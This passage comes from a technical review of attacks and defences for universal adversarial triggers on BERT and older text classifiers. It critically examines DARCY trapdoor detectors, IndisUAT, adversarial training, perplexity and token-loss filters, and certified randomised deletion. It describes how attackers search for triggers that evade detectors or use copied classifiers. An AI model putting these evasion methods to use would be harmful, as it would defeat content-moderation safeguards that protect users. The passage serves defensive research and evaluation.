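A single trapdoor gave poor protection. On SST it flagged 1.6% of attacked texts and 1.6% of harmless ones, so a flag did not help tell them apart. An attacker who ignores 20 words can probably avoid one trapdoor and the words most similar to it, but avoiding five is harder. Using five trapdoors barely changed performance on unattacked texts, where BERT's F1 score stayed within half a point of the undefended classifier's on every dataset.

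SelfATK did better than DARCY on Movie Reviews and worse on the other three datasets, with almost the same false positive rates. Its results were also erratic. It caught 87.5% of novice attacks but 95.2% of advanced ones on Movie Reviews, and 65.7% and 82.5% on SST. There is no obvious reason why an attacker who gives up the best words should be easier to catch, so part of the difference may come from chance variation between searches. Le and colleagues averaged at least three runs, which may be too few to tell whether a ten-point gap is real. For a defender, SelfATK has the advantage of adding no new weakness to the classifier.

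BERT made detection easier than the older networks did on some datasets but not others. On AG News, DARCY with five trapdoors had a false positive rate of 0.1% with BERT, compared with 9.3% with the recurrent network and 14.7% with the CNN. On Subjectivity, though, BERT's rate of 6.2% was the highest of the three. Le and colleagues claim in their abstract that the rate is below 2% "in most cases", but with BERT it was that low on only two of the four datasets.

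The results table also doesn't show how often the advanced attacker's triggers misled the classifier. Rejecting the best 20 candidates at every step presumably produces a weaker trigger, and failing to detect a trigger matters less if it rarely misleads the classifier.

### Attackers who know about the trapdoors

An adaptive attacker knows the method but doesn't have the detector. They run the trigger search on the classifier several times, train their own detector by treating the results as likely trapdoors, and then look for a trigger it doesn't flag. Le and colleagues tested this attack on Movie Reviews and Subjectivity with ten searches. With one trapdoor per label, the original detector's true positive rate fell almost to zero. The rate was about 90% in most cases with more than five trapdoors, and above 98% with ten or more.

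Running more searches did little to help the attacker, because they usually ended on the same few trapdoors even when they started from different random words. The attacker's copy therefore never learned about the other trapdoors.

An advanced adaptive attacker also ignores the best candidates. With up to five trapdoors per label, ignoring ten candidates instead of one cut the true positive rate by as much as 20%. Fifteen trapdoors removed this effect. When the attacker ignored 30 of the 40 shortlisted candidates, the defender needed about 30 trapdoors per label, mainly because the CNN was more vulnerable than the recurrent network or BERT.

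The oracle attacker has access to the detector and includes it in the search, so each new word must mislead the classifier without setting off the detector. Le and colleagues report that detection fell sharply against this attacker, regardless of the number of trapdoors. Using five trapdoors instead of one made the drop smaller for the CNN, but they conclude that access to the detector is the key to defeating this kind of defence.

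DARCY's protection therefore depends on keeping its small network secret, even though it assumes the attacker has the large classifier. That is plausible if the attacker has stolen or reconstructed only the classifier, but much less so if a company distributes both networks in an app or an employee leaks them. Peng and colleagues have since designed another attack to get past DARCY.

Attackers can also avoid the trapdoors by searching for a trigger in a copy of the defended classifier. Le and colleagues' black-box attacker queries the classifier and trains the copy on its answers. If the copy inherits the trapdoors, however, the search will still find them. In tests with CNNs, trapdoors carried over to some degree on every dataset except SST, and Le and colleagues call for more research before drawing conclusions.

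An attacker could fine-tune a separate classifier on public film reviews and search for triggers on that classifier, which would have no trapdoors. Tsymboi and colleagues' transfer tests showed that triggers found this way can still work on the target. DARCY's detector is trained on the patterns that trapdoors produce in the last layer, and these triggers might produce a different pattern. Le and colleagues' black-box test does not cover this case, which may be more common in practice than theft of the classifier's weights.

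### When attacks are rare

A false positive rate of 4% can overwhelm the people who check the alarms. Suppose a website receives 100,000 messages, of which 100 contain a trigger, and its detector performs as DARCY did on Movie Reviews against the advanced attacker.

| | Messages | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| With a trigger | 100 | about 85 |
| Harmless | 99,900 | about 4,000 |

Only about 2% of the alarms would be correct. If a moderator spent 30 seconds on each flagged message, checking them all would take 34 hours, and 15 attacks would still get through. Catching those 15 would barely change the share of alarms that are correct, whereas halving the false positive rate would remove about 2,000 false alarms. With the AG News rates, the same detector would catch 94 attacks and raise about 100 false alarms, which a moderator could check in under two hours.

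The proportion of alarms that are correct also rises during a large attack. If 10,000 of the 100,000 messages contained a trigger, the Movie Reviews rates would give 8,530 correct alarms and 3,600 false ones, so about 70% of alarms would be correct.

Universal triggers also give the moderator an advantage that substitution attacks don't. If all 100 attacked messages contain the same three words, those words will appear in all 85 correct alarms but in hardly any of the false ones. The moderator could identify the trigger by counting unusual phrases in the flagged messages, then search all 100,000 messages for it to find the 15 that the detector missed. An attacker can make this harder by using many different triggers.

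### Testing how easily the answer changes

Other detectors need no trapdoors. Gao, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *On the Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Efficient Data-free Adversarial Detection*, proposed one called UAPAD, which checks how easily the classifier changes its answer. It uses a universal perturbation, a single fixed shift *δ* in the embeddings that changes the classifier's answer on most texts when applied at full strength. UAPAD applies half of it and flags the text *x* if

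*f*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x* + 0.5 *δ*)

where *f* gives the predicted label. The reasoning is that substitution attacks make as few changes as possible and so leave the text just across the boundary between two labels. A modest push moves such a text back, while an ordinary text keeps its label.

The defender can calculate *δ* without the classifier's training data. They take texts from an unrelated collection and adjust their embeddings until the classifier is more than 85% confident about each one. They then look for one shift of limited size that raises the loss on all of them together. The check adds little time because the classifier can process the original and shifted versions in parallel. Checking 1,500 SST reviews took 3.58 seconds, compared with 3.42 seconds for ordinary classification.

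Gao and colleagues tested UAPAD on BERT-base against TextFooler and two other substitution attacks. The figures below are for TextFooler and give the share of texts that UAPAD correctly identified as altered or unaltered.

| Dataset | Successful attacks only | Failed attacks included |
|---|---|---|
| SST | 83.7% | 80.7% |
| IMDB film reviews | 84.1% | 78.3% |
| AG News | 95.8% | 88.6% |

These scores don't separate missed attacks from false alarms. If half of the SST texts in the easier test were altered, the accuracy and the F1 score of 83.1% together imply a true positive rate of about 80% and a false positive rate of about 13%. On the website with 100,000 messages, that would mean about 13,000 false alarms.

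Gao and colleagues did not test universal triggers, and UAPAD may well miss them. A trigger search keeps lowering the average loss after the label changes, which moves many texts far beyond the boundary. Le and colleagues report indirect evidence of this. One of their comparison methods flags texts about which the classifier is uncertain, and its AUC on BERT ranged from 20.9% to 38.4%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Texts with triggers therefore usually received more confident predictions than harmless texts, and a small push is less likely to change a confident prediction. Natural wording would not directly affect UAPAD, which does not measure how a phrase reads.

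### Removing one word at a time

*Universal detection method for mitigating adversarial text attacks through token loss information* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2024) detects triggers on the basis that their words should matter more to the classifier than the words around them. The method removes each token in turn, runs the classifier on the remaining text and calculates a value from the resulting loss. It flags a text if the largest and smallest values differ by more than a threshold, usually 1.2. In one review attacked with "ransacked sorriest garbage", the three trigger words had values between 1.9 and 3.7, while ordinary words such as "by" had values of about 7.

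The method needs no retraining, but it runs the classifier once per token. Chen and colleagues tested it on universal triggers, but only with a recurrent network, so there are no results for a pretrained encoder.

Chen and colleagues make an unfair comparison when they present their method as better overall than DARCY. The DARCY figures in their table match those that Le and colleagues reported for a recurrent network facing the advanced attacker, while the figures for the other methods match those for the novice attacker. Chen and colleagues used the ordinary trigger search, so the novice results are the right ones to compare. Each cell below gives the true positive rate followed by the false positive rate.

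| Dataset | Token loss | DARCY, as Chen and colleagues quote it | DARCY, novice attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 99.5% / 28.6% | 89.4% / 3.2% | 100.0% / 0.8% |
| Movie Reviews | 96.2% / 16.8% | 87.6% / 2.9% | 99.5% / 1.0% |
| AG News | 99.6% / 6.8% | 99.8% / 9.3% | 99.8% / 6.8% |

DARCY does better on both film-review datasets and about equally well on AG News. Chen and colleagues attribute their detector's false alarms to short texts, in which one ordinary word can strongly influence the classifier's answer. A five-word review containing "dreadful" may look much like an attack. An extra threshold roughly halved the false positive rate on short texts.

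Natural, grammatical wording would not by itself hide a trigger from this method, because the method measures each word's influence on the classifier. But a longer phrase could spread its influence over eight words, as some of Song and colleagues' triggers may do, and removing any one word might then have little effect.

Perplexity filters also remove one word at a time, but they measure the effect on a language model instead of the classifier. Perplexity is higher when a text is harder for the language model to predict. "Zoning" at the start of a film review raises it, so removing the word should lower it. Xu and colleagues simplified ONION, an existing perplexity filter, and tried it on their prompt-based classifiers built on RoBERTa-large. Their version deletes every word whose removal lowers the perplexity under GPT-2, then passes the remaining text to the classifier instead of withholding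 the whole text.

The filter worked fairly well on universal triggers. On SST, it cut the success rate of the strongest five-token triggers from 62.6% to 14.4%, and on hate speech it cut the rate from 51.1% to 17.9%. Without a filter, five random words succeeded on 33.0% of the same texts for SST and 29.2% for hate speech. But the filter also deleted ordinary words, which lowered accuracy on unattacked texts by 2.5 percentage points on SST and 5.0 on hate speech.

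These triggers were easy to detect because they consisted of stray web-page text. In *Text Laundering*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues tested ONION on BERT classifiers that an attacker had secretly trained to react to a particular signal. When the signal was the stray token "cf", ONION cut the attack's success from 100% to 18.4% on SST, 48.2% on Movie Reviews and 51.2% on AG News. When the signal was a biblical style of writing, success on SST fell only from 86.7% to 85.2%. They did not test universal triggers, but their results show how much ONION depends on individual words being out of place.

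Natural-sounding triggers exploit this dependence. Deleting one word from "combined energy efficiency" may make the phrase harder to predict, in which case the filter keeps the word. *LinkPrompt* (2024) reports a test of a similar filter on natural triggers aimed at prompt-based classifiers. The filter generally reduced the success of these triggers less than that of Xu and colleagues' triggers. For the most natural ones, which were weaker to begin with, success rose after filtering, and the classifiers' accuracy fell heavily.

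Arockiaraj and colleagues also say their grammatical phrases are harder to detect. Some of Song and colleagues' SNLI triggers were more predictable than real hypotheses, so no perplexity threshold could remove them without also removing much of the real text.

Such triggers can harm a fine-tuned encoder even if the attacker never used an encoder to find them. Song and colleagues made natural triggers for a recurrent network and tried them on a BERT classifier trained on SST. BERT's accuracy fell from 92.9% to 79.0% on positive reviews and from 91.2% to 40.0% on negative reviews. An attacker could find these phrases without using a classifier that contains trapdoors, and perplexity filters are worst at detecting natural wording like this.

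## How far accuracy falls in defended models

Peng and colleagues ran the most direct test of triggers against defended BERT classifiers. They designed the IndisUAT attack to get past DARCY, and also used it on classifiers trained with PGD, FreeAT and FreeLB. They claim in the abstract that it reduces the accuracy of adversarially trained BERT "by at least 34.0%". That figure is the smallest of six losses in their results, but several other figures in the paper are inconsistent with each other.

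### The experiments

The attack selects triggers, three tokens long by default, to cause errors and evade DARCY's detector. Peng and colleagues attacked a CNN, a recurrent network (RNN) and the base version of BERT. They tested DARCY with five trapdoors on all four datasets, but adversarial training only on Subjectivity and AG News, so there are no results for adversarially trained classifiers on film reviews.

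The reported results are averages over at least five runs, without error bars or ranges. It is not stated whether each run involved training a new classifier, searching for a new trigger, or both.

The paper prints two triggers with the sentences they follow. "Wolken mitzi cops" comes after a line of plot summary, and "crap generic depiction" comes after a factual sentence about a film by Steven Soderbergh. If the Soderbergh sentence comes from the Subjectivity dataset, as its style suggests, the trigger adds an opinion to a factual statement, and a classifier that then labels the text as opinion is arguably right.

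Peng and colleagues checked the altered texts with a program that scores how similar two sentences are in meaning. It gave the Soderbergh pair 0.92 out of 1. But adding three words to a sentence of about twenty leaves most of it unchanged, so a high score is expected and does not show that the original label is still correct.

### BERT after adversarial training

The table shows BERT's accuracy before and after the attack. The last two columns are subtractions, with chance accuracy taken as 50% on Subjectivity and 25% on AG News.

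| Dataset | Training | No attack | Under attack | Loss (points) | Distance from chance under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjectivity | Ordinary | 94.4% | 48.8% | 45.6 | −1.2 |
| Subjectivity | PGD | 94.5% | 43.8% | 50.7 | −6.2 |
| Subjectivity | FreeAT | 94.9% | 42.7% | 52.2 | −7.3 |
| Subjectivity | FreeLB | 94.9% | 44.1% | 50.8 | −5.9 |
| AG News | Ordinary | 88.7% | 32.9% | 55.8 | +7.9 |
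| AG News | PGD | 88.8% | 44.6% | 44.2 | +19.6 |
| AG News | FreeAT | 92.5% | 58.5% | 34.0 | +33.5 |
| AG News | FreeLB | 87.5% | 19.4% | 68.1 | −5.6 |

The 34.0 points in the abstract is the accuracy FreeAT lost on AG News, the smallest loss in six measurements. The largest, 68.1 points, was on the same dataset. The abstract's "at least" applies only to these six measurements, and a different dataset or defence could give a smaller loss.

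On Subjectivity, all three kinds of adversarial training left BERT 5 to 7 points worse under attack than ordinary training did. These differences are not much larger than the sampling error on this small test set, so they are weak evidence that adversarial training did harm, but they do suggest that it gave no substantial protection. All four classifiers ended below 50%, which is less accurate than random guessing.

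The AG News results are less uniform. PGD and FreeAT reduced the loss of accuracy by 11.6 and 21.8 points, but FreeLB increased it by 12.3 and left the classifier below chance. Sampling error is far too small to explain these differences, so they must come from how the classifiers were trained or how well each trigger search went.

Peng and colleagues probably calculated accuracy only on the texts that each trigger was meant to mislead. Their RNN scored 7.7% on Subjectivity under attack, far below 50%, the lowest accuracy a single trigger could cause on the whole test set.

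If the table's figures leave out texts that already belong to the trigger's target class, a trigger pasted into all incoming texts would lower overall accuracy by less than the table shows. Suppose FreeAT's 58.5% on AG News covers three of the four classes, and the classifier labels every text in the fourth correctly. Overall accuracy would be (3 × 58.5 + 100) / 4, or 68.9%, and the loss would be about 24 points instead of 34. The table's figure is the relevant one for an attacker who wants one specific mistake, such as getting unfavourable reviews labelled favourable.

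### The same training in older networks

Adversarial training helped the CNN, and especially the RNN, much more than it helped BERT. The averages below are calculated from Peng and colleagues' table. Each figure for ordinary training is the mean of two results, one per dataset, and each figure for adversarial training is the mean of six.

| Network | Loss, ordinary training | Loss, adversarial training | Accuracy under attack, ordinary | Accuracy under attack, adversarial |
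|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 57.2 points | 18.2 points | 30.2% | 70.1% |
| CNN | 66.7 points | 43.0 points | 19.2% | 44.9% |
| BERT | 50.7 points | 50.0 points | 40.9% | 42.2% |

Under attack, BERT was the most accurate of the three networks with ordinary training but the least accurate with adversarial training. The RNN did best on AG News, where its accuracy stayed between 78.3% and 79.8% after all three kinds of adversarial training.

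The older networks had more room to improve, since after ordinary training the RNN scored 7.7% on Subjectivity and the CNN scored 12.1%. But the RNN overtook BERT on that dataset after adversarial training, scoring between 55.5% and 66.3% while BERT scored between 42.7% and 44.1%.

The training may also have been too mild for BERT. PGD, FreeAT and FreeLB all limit how far the defender can shift the embeddings, and the same limit could be large relative to the older networks' GloVe vectors but small relative to BERT's embeddings. Peng and colleagues report neither the limit nor the number of steps, and other researchers' choices vary widely. Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, used FreeLB with limits from 0.15 to 0.6 and three steps. Wang and Lin used a limit of 1 and five steps. *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP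 Models Adversarially Robust* (2023) describes a stronger version, FreeLB++, with a limit of 1 and ten steps. FreeLB's loss of 68.1 points on AG News may therefore be due more to the settings than to the method.

It also matters which classifier the attackers used to find the triggers. The search needs a DARCY detector, and a classifier trained only with PGD doesn't have one. Peng and colleagues do not explain how they dealt with this. They may have built a detector for each defended classifier, or they may have reused triggers found on DARCY-protected classifiers. There is some evidence of reuse, because the RNN's scores of 7.7% and 52.6% under attack and the CNN's 12.1% appear both in the DARCY results and as the undefended scores in the adversarial training results.

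If the triggers were reused, the comparison partly tests whether they transfer from the original models to the defended ones. An RNN retrained with PGD may differ enough from the original that the old triggers no longer work, whereas the BERT classifiers all start from the same pretrained weights and may remain vulnerable to the same phrases. An attacker who ran a new search on the defended RNN could then lower its accuracy much further than the table shows.

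Results from Arockiaraj and colleagues give another reason for caution about the RNN. Retraining their classifier on the triggers themselves raised its accuracy on attacked SST reviews by about 46 points. Peng and colleagues trained their RNN with small shifts in the embeddings and no triggers, yet its accuracy on Subjectivity rose by 48 to 59 points. The datasets and attacks differ, but it would be surprising if the less direct method worked better.

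The AG News results may partly reflect how well each classifier had learned its task. The four BERT classifiers rank in the same order of accuracy with and without an attack (FreeAT, PGD, ordinary training, FreeLB). The four CNN classifiers also keep the same order, with PGD first and ordinary training last. Without an attack, BERT trained with FreeAT was already 3.8 points more accurate than ordinarily trained BERT, so some of its advantage under attack may come from generally better training. However, the Subjectivity results for BERT do not follow this pattern.

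Results on substitution attacks provide some independent support for the finding about BERT. On SST, Wang and Lin found that PGD raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler only from 6.6% to 8.7%, and FreeLB raised it to 8.6%. PGD raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 7.8% to 8.8% and DeBERTa's from 8.6% to 8.7%. They note that researchers often attribute such weak results to the perturbations, which may not resemble real altered texts. This mismatch could explain why BERT gained so little, but it also exists in an RNN, so it does not explain the difference between the networks. Wang and Lin tested only pretrained encoders, so their results cannot explain that difference either.

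### BERT protected by DARCY

The next table compares IndisUAT with Wallace and colleagues' ordinary trigger search on BERT with five trapdoors. The detection columns give the true positive rate followed by the false positive rate.

| Dataset | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, ordinary trigger | Accuracy, IndisUAT | Detection, ordinary trigger | Detection, IndisUAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | 81.1% | 64.4% | 15.5% | 91.7% / 13.0% | 49.8% / 30.5% |
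| Subjectivity | 93.1% | 85.4% | 49.3% | 85.0% / 26.5% | 57.6% / 56.9% |
| SST | 80.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 89.4% / 1.6% | 100.0% / 100.0% |
| AG News | 88.0% | 53.3% | 62.7% | 91.1% / 27.5% | 32.4% / 13.1% |

On Subjectivity, the detector flagged attacked and harmless texts at almost the same rate, so it could not reliably tell them apart. On Movie Reviews and AG News, it still flagged attacked texts about 19 percentage points more often than harmless ones.

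An attacker benefits only from errors that the detector misses. If we assume that errors and alarms are independent, we can estimate how often this happens by multiplying the share of attacked texts that BERT misclassified by the share that the detector did not flag. On AG News, this gives 46.7% × 8.9%, or about 4%, for ordinary triggers and 37.3% × 67.6%, or about 25%, for IndisUAT. By this estimate, IndisUAT was the more effective attack there even though it caused fewer errors. The estimate also rises from 3% to 42% on Movie Reviews and from 2% to 21% on Subjectivity.

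On SST, the detector flagged every text, including harmless ones. No attacked review would have got through, but a website using this detector would have had to withhold every review or turn the detector off. Peng and colleagues say that the true positive rate for BERT fell by at least 27.4 points on all datasets, but on SST it rose from 89.4% to 100%.

The triggers probably did not cause the detector's failure on SST. The false positive rate depends only on harmless texts, which the attacker does not alter, so a given detector and threshold should produce the same rate under every attack. Yet the rate for BERT on SST is 1.6% in the test of ordinary triggers, 100% in the test of IndisUAT and about 99% in tests of three substitution attacks. Peng and colleagues must have used different detectors, thresholds or harmless texts in these tests, but they do not explain the difference.

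The comparison with ordinary triggers is also odd for BERT on Movie Reviews and Subjectivity, where IndisUAT did far more damage. An ordinary search only has to find triggers that cause errors, while IndisUAT's triggers must also evade the detector. This extra condition cannot make the best available trigger more harmful, so the ordinary search must have missed some very effective triggers, unless it had fewer words to choose from. That is even more surprising because DARCY deliberately creates effective triggers for the search to find. Ordinary triggers cut the accuracy of the RNN and the CNN to between 0.0% and 8.7% on the four datasets, but left BERT at 64.4% on Movie Reviews and 85.4% on Subjectivity. This suggests that either the search or the trapdoor training worked poorly on BERT, so the true difference in harm between the two attacks is probably smaller than the table indicates.

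### What the attacker needs to know

IndisUAT searches for a trigger using the classifier's gradients and the detector's output. Peng and colleagues still call it a black-box attack, apparently because using the trigger afterwards requires access to neither network.

Le and colleagues had already found DARCY weak against an attacker with access to both the classifier and the detector, whom they call the oracle. In their introduction, Peng and colleagues discuss only two of the weaker attackers from the DARCY paper. Their results show how badly DARCY can do when the attacker knows its detector, but they do not test DARCY with a secret detector.

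### Adding more trapdoors

Stronger attackers can force a defender to use many trapdoors. Peng and colleagues found that 50 trapdoors lowered their CNN's accuracy by 34.64 points even without an attack, which would take a CNN from 85% to about 50%. They conclude that a defender cannot keep adding trapdoors to stop IndisUAT.

The number of trapdoors affected BERT less than it affected the older networks. The table compares IndisUAT's effect on BERT with five trapdoors and with 20. The falls in detection are relative to the true positive rate for ordinary triggers.

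| Dataset | Loss of accuracy, 5 trapdoors | Loss of accuracy, 20 trapdoors | Fall in detection, 5 trapdoors | Fall in detection, 20 trapdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | 65.6 points | 38.2 points | 41.9 points | 53.1 points |
| Subjectivity | 43.8 points | 37.8 points | 27.4 points | 31.9 points |

If the figures for five and 20 trapdoors use the same starting points, the extra trapdoors made the triggers less harmful but harder to detect. The smaller accuracy losses on Movie Reviews favour DARCY, which Peng and colleagues do not discuss, but the difference may only reflect variation between searches.

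### Transfer to a classifier with pretrained embeddings

Peng and colleagues also tried their triggers on the SNLI sentence-pair dataset. They searched for triggers on one network with GloVe vectors, then tested them on a second GloVe network and on an ELMo version of it. None of these networks had a detector or defensive training, so the experiment tests only the effect of pretraining. The table gives the average loss of accuracy over five trigger words, recalculated from the individual results.

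| Correct label | GloVe network used in the search | Second GloVe network | Second network with ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 89.0 points | 88.4 points | 85.4 points |
| Neutral | 71.6 points | 63.7 points | 29.5 points |
| Contradiction | 13.3 points | 9.2 points | 10.6 points |

ELMo more than halved the loss of accuracy on neutral pairs. With "spacecraft" as the trigger, the second GloVe network labelled 8.5% of neutral pairs correctly, compared with 72.6% for the ELMo version. Wallace and colleagues had found no such benefit in their test, perhaps because searching for triggers on both GloVe networks at once produced words that transferred more reliably to the ELMo version. On entailment pairs, ELMo gave almost no protection in either study.

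Two of the averages Peng and colleagues report for ELMo, losses of 33.8 points on neutral pairs and 84.3 on entailment pairs, do not match the results printed above them, so they had to be recalculated. The differences are small and do not change the overall findings.

Their results for question answering are harder to use. The paper labels them as F1 scores, for which a lower number would mean more damage, but the 31.6 for "why" questions exactly matches the attack success rate that Wallace and colleagues reported. For the text generator GPT-2, Peng and colleagues print a few racist and abusive outputs but don't say how often the triggers produced them.

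### Conflicting figures

Four conflicts in Peng and colleagues' paper bear directly on BERT.

| Figure or claim | Conflicting figure |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on AG News under attack is 62.7%, in the DARCY results | It is 32.9% for undefended BERT, in the adversarial training results |
| Accuracy falls by at least 27.3 points on every dataset, in the DARCY test | It falls by 25.3 points on AG News |
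| Detection falls by at least 27.4 points on every dataset | It rises by 10.6 points on SST |
| Adversarially trained BERT loses 44.2 to 68.1 points on AG News | With FreeAT it loses 34.0 points |

The 27.3 is probably a misprint for 25.3, and the range starting at 44.2 leaves out FreeAT. These are minor errors, and the abstract's figures for the RNN and the CNN do match the tables.

The conflict between 62.7% and 32.9% is much more serious. The classifier in the DARCY test contains trapdoors and the other presumably does not, which could explain the gap, although the corresponding scores on Subjectivity are close, at 49.3% and 48.8%, and both of the RNN's scores are identical in the two experiments. If 62.7% were the right score for undefended BERT, its loss on AG News would be 26.0 points instead of 55.8, and its average loss over the two datasets would be 35.8 instead of 50.7. Adversarial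 training, with an average loss of 50.0 points, would appear to make BERT considerably more vulnerable instead of making no difference.

The low accuracy of Peng and colleagues' BERT without an attack is another reason for doubt. They report 80.2% on SST, only 1.9 points above their RNN. Wang and Lin report 91.5% for BERT on a version of SST, and the DARCY paper by Le and colleagues, which also circulated as *Detecting Universal Trigger's Adversarial Attack with Honeypot* (2020), gives an F1 score of about 94%. The gap is smaller on Subjectivity, where undefended BERT scored 94.4% in Peng and colleagues' tests and 97.4% in Wang and colleagues'. A poorly fine-tuned BERT might be easier to mislead than one an engineer would use.

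The SST results are the least reliable. Ordinary triggers left BERT with 64.4% accuracy on Movie Reviews but 0.0% on SST, although both datasets consist of short film reviews. The three detection scores for ordinary triggers on SST are also identical to those Le and colleagues had already published for BERT on SST, from a test in which the attacker skipped the best 20 candidates. Peng and colleagues may have taken these numbers from the earlier paper instead of measuring them.

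The AUC column shows the same pattern. In 22 of the 24 combinations of dataset, network and trigger type, the AUC is the average of the true positive rate and the share of harmless texts that the detector does not flag. For ordinary triggers on Movie Reviews, that is (91.7 + 87.0) / 2, or about 89.4. In one of the two exceptions, ordinary triggers on SST, the formula gives 93.9 but the published AUC is 94.6. An AUC calculated this way describes only one threshold, so the low values for IndisUAT do not rule out that another threshold would separate attacked texts from harmless ones.

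The substitution attacks on BERT also gave suspicious results. Peng and colleagues allowed each of the three attacks to change at most three words. Under every attack, accuracy was between 47.6% and 49.2% on the two film-review datasets and between 24.7% and 25.1% on AG News, roughly what a classifier would score by giving every text the same label. There is no particular reason for accuracy under a substitution attack to stop falling at chance, and in Jin and colleagues' experiment TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy far below that level. The detector also flagged at least 98.9% of harmless texts in these tests, so the classifier, the detector or both may have malfunctioned.

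### Publication and later tests

Peng and colleagues posted the paper as a preprint on 5 September 2024. In February 2026, its public record still showed one version and no journal or conference publication, and there seems to be no independent replication. Peng and colleagues write in the introduction that they will release the code after publication and in an appendix that they are releasing it, but they don't say where to find it.

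Later studies of defended encoders do not fill the gap. Wang and Lin used only substitution attacks, as did Wang and colleagues in their tests of PuRE. Abouzaid and colleagues still used FreeLB as a comparison method in June 2026, but their main model was Llama 3 8B, a text generator. They tested it with misspellings, word substitutions and attempts to override a chatbot's instructions. Arockiaraj and colleagues did test universal triggers, although probably not on a pretrained encoder. They noticed some randomness in training and evaluation, which they attribute to the small size of SST.

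Repeating the BERT experiment should not be expensive, since Peng and colleagues ran all their experiments on machines with an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. A replication would need to run a new trigger search on each defended classifier and report how much the results vary between runs. It would also need to state how far the defender was allowed to shift the embeddings, because a limit too small for BERT could explain most of the difference between BERT and the older networks.

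## Guarantees against inserted words and pretrained models used as filters

Repeating Peng and colleagues' experiment would show how defended classifiers cope with the triggers that one search finds, but a better search might find more damaging ones. Some defences instead provide a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that no insertion of up to *d* words into a given text can change the classifier's answer. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the weights and the details of the defence, whereas DARCY needs to keep its detector secret.

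Certified accuracy is the share of test texts that the classifier both labels correctly and can certify. Accuracy under the worst possible attack is at least the certified accuracy and at most the accuracy under any particular attack. For example, if a classifier has a certified accuracy of 40% for three inserted words and scores 60% under one three-word trigger, its accuracy under the worst possible three-word trigger is between 40% and 60%.

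A certificate guarantees that the classifier's answer stays the same, but that answer can still be wrong. If a classifier labels "this movie is awesome" as positive and certifies that answer against one inserted word, it must also label "this movie is not awesome" as positive. Strong certificates are therefore undesirable for very short texts whose meaning depends on one word.

### Voting on shortened texts

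Randomised deletion gives certificates by classifying many copies of a text, each with parts deleted at random, and taking a vote. *RS-Del* (2023) introduced the method and applied it to malware detection. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) extended it to text classification with any number of classes, using RoBERTa-base.

The defender chooses a deletion rate, such as 90%, and fine-tunes RoBERTa on texts shortened at that rate. To classify a new text, the program makes 1,000 copies, deletes each word of each copy independently with probability 0.9, and outputs the label that RoBERTa gives most often. It then classifies another 4,000 copies, shortened the same way, to estimate how large that label's majority is.

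If an attacker adds a three-word trigger, all three words disappear from a copy with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%, leaving text that random deletion could have produced from the original. The attacker can influence only the other 27.1% of copies.

If the original text would have received 80% of the votes for "positive" and 20% for "negative", the worst case with the trigger is as follows.

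| Label | Votes without the trigger | Worst case with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 80% | 0.729 × 80% = 58.3% |
| Negative | 20% | 0.729 × 20% + 27.1% = 41.7% |

"Positive" still wins, whatever the three words are. With an original vote of 65% to 35%, the worst case would be 47.4% to 52.6%, so "positive" would not be guaranteed to win.

Huang and colleagues' main certificate also covers deleted and replaced words. It holds for up to *r* edits of any kind, where *r* is the largest whole number that satisfies

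*p*^*r* ≥ 1 − *g* / 2

Here *p* is the deletion rate and *g* is the gap between the vote shares of the top two labels. The program uses cautious estimates of both shares, so that each certificate holds with 95% confidence. A vote of 80% to 20% gives a gap of 0.6, which makes the right-hand side 0.7. At a deletion rate of 0.9, the certificate then covers three edits, because 0.9³ is 0.729 and 0.9⁴ is 0.656. Even a unanimous vote, which lowers the right-hand side to 0.5, covers only six edits at this rate, because 0.9⁷ is less than 0.5.

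A higher deletion rate can cover more edits, but it leaves RoBERTa fewer words to classify. At 90%, a 21-word film review shrinks to about two words on average, and about one copy in nine has no words left. The table shows the effect on accuracy. The median certificate is the number of edits that at least half of the test texts could withstand.

| Dataset | Average words | Ordinary RoBERTa | 90% deletion: accuracy | 90% deletion: median certificate | 95% deletion: accuracy | 95% deletion: median certificate |
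|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 | 94.8% | 91.7% | 3 edits | 87.8% | 3 edits |
| IMDB film reviews | 231 | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 edits | 85.6% | 3 edits |
| Spam | 228 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 edits | 97.8% | 10 edits |
| Unreliable news | 270 | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 edits | 96.1% | 10 edits |
| Satirical news | 385 | 94.2% | 93.2% | 5 edits | 92.1% | 8 edits |

The method works best on long texts with many clues to the right label. Spam apparently remains recognizable after losing 90% of its words. IMDB reviews are about as long, but their certificates were much weaker, and Huang and colleagues suggest that sentiment can depend on a single adjective. At a deletion rate of 99%, accuracy on AG News fell to chance level (25.1%) because the average article had less than half a word left.

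On AG News with 90% deletion, at least half of the articles had certificates for three edits, and the classifier mislabelled 8.3% of all articles. At least 42% of articles were therefore both correctly labelled and safe from any three-word trigger. The true figure should be higher, because a guarantee against three inserted words requires a gap of only 0.37, compared with 0.54 for three edits of any kind.

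This floor is not directly comparable with Peng and colleagues' 32.9% for ordinary BERT, because their figure probably leaves out articles in the trigger's target class. A better attack could also lower their figure, but not the floor.

Huang and colleagues did not test universal triggers, but they ran five attacks that tailor their changes to each text. BAE-I, which inserts words, reduced accuracy on IMDB to 28.1% for ordinary RoBERTa and 71.1% for the voting classifier. Under TextFooler, the figures were 8.0% and 54.0%. These comparisons somewhat favour the voting classifier, because the researchers stopped any attack that reached ten minutes and counted it as a failure. BAE-I averaged 461 seconds per IMDB review against the voting classifier, so many attacks probably ran out of time.

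Voting is also slow. Classifying and certifying one AG News article took 2.4 seconds on an A100, a data-centre graphics card, so 100,000 messages of similar length would take about 66 hours on one card. Training, however, took less time than training ordinary RoBERTa because the texts were so short.

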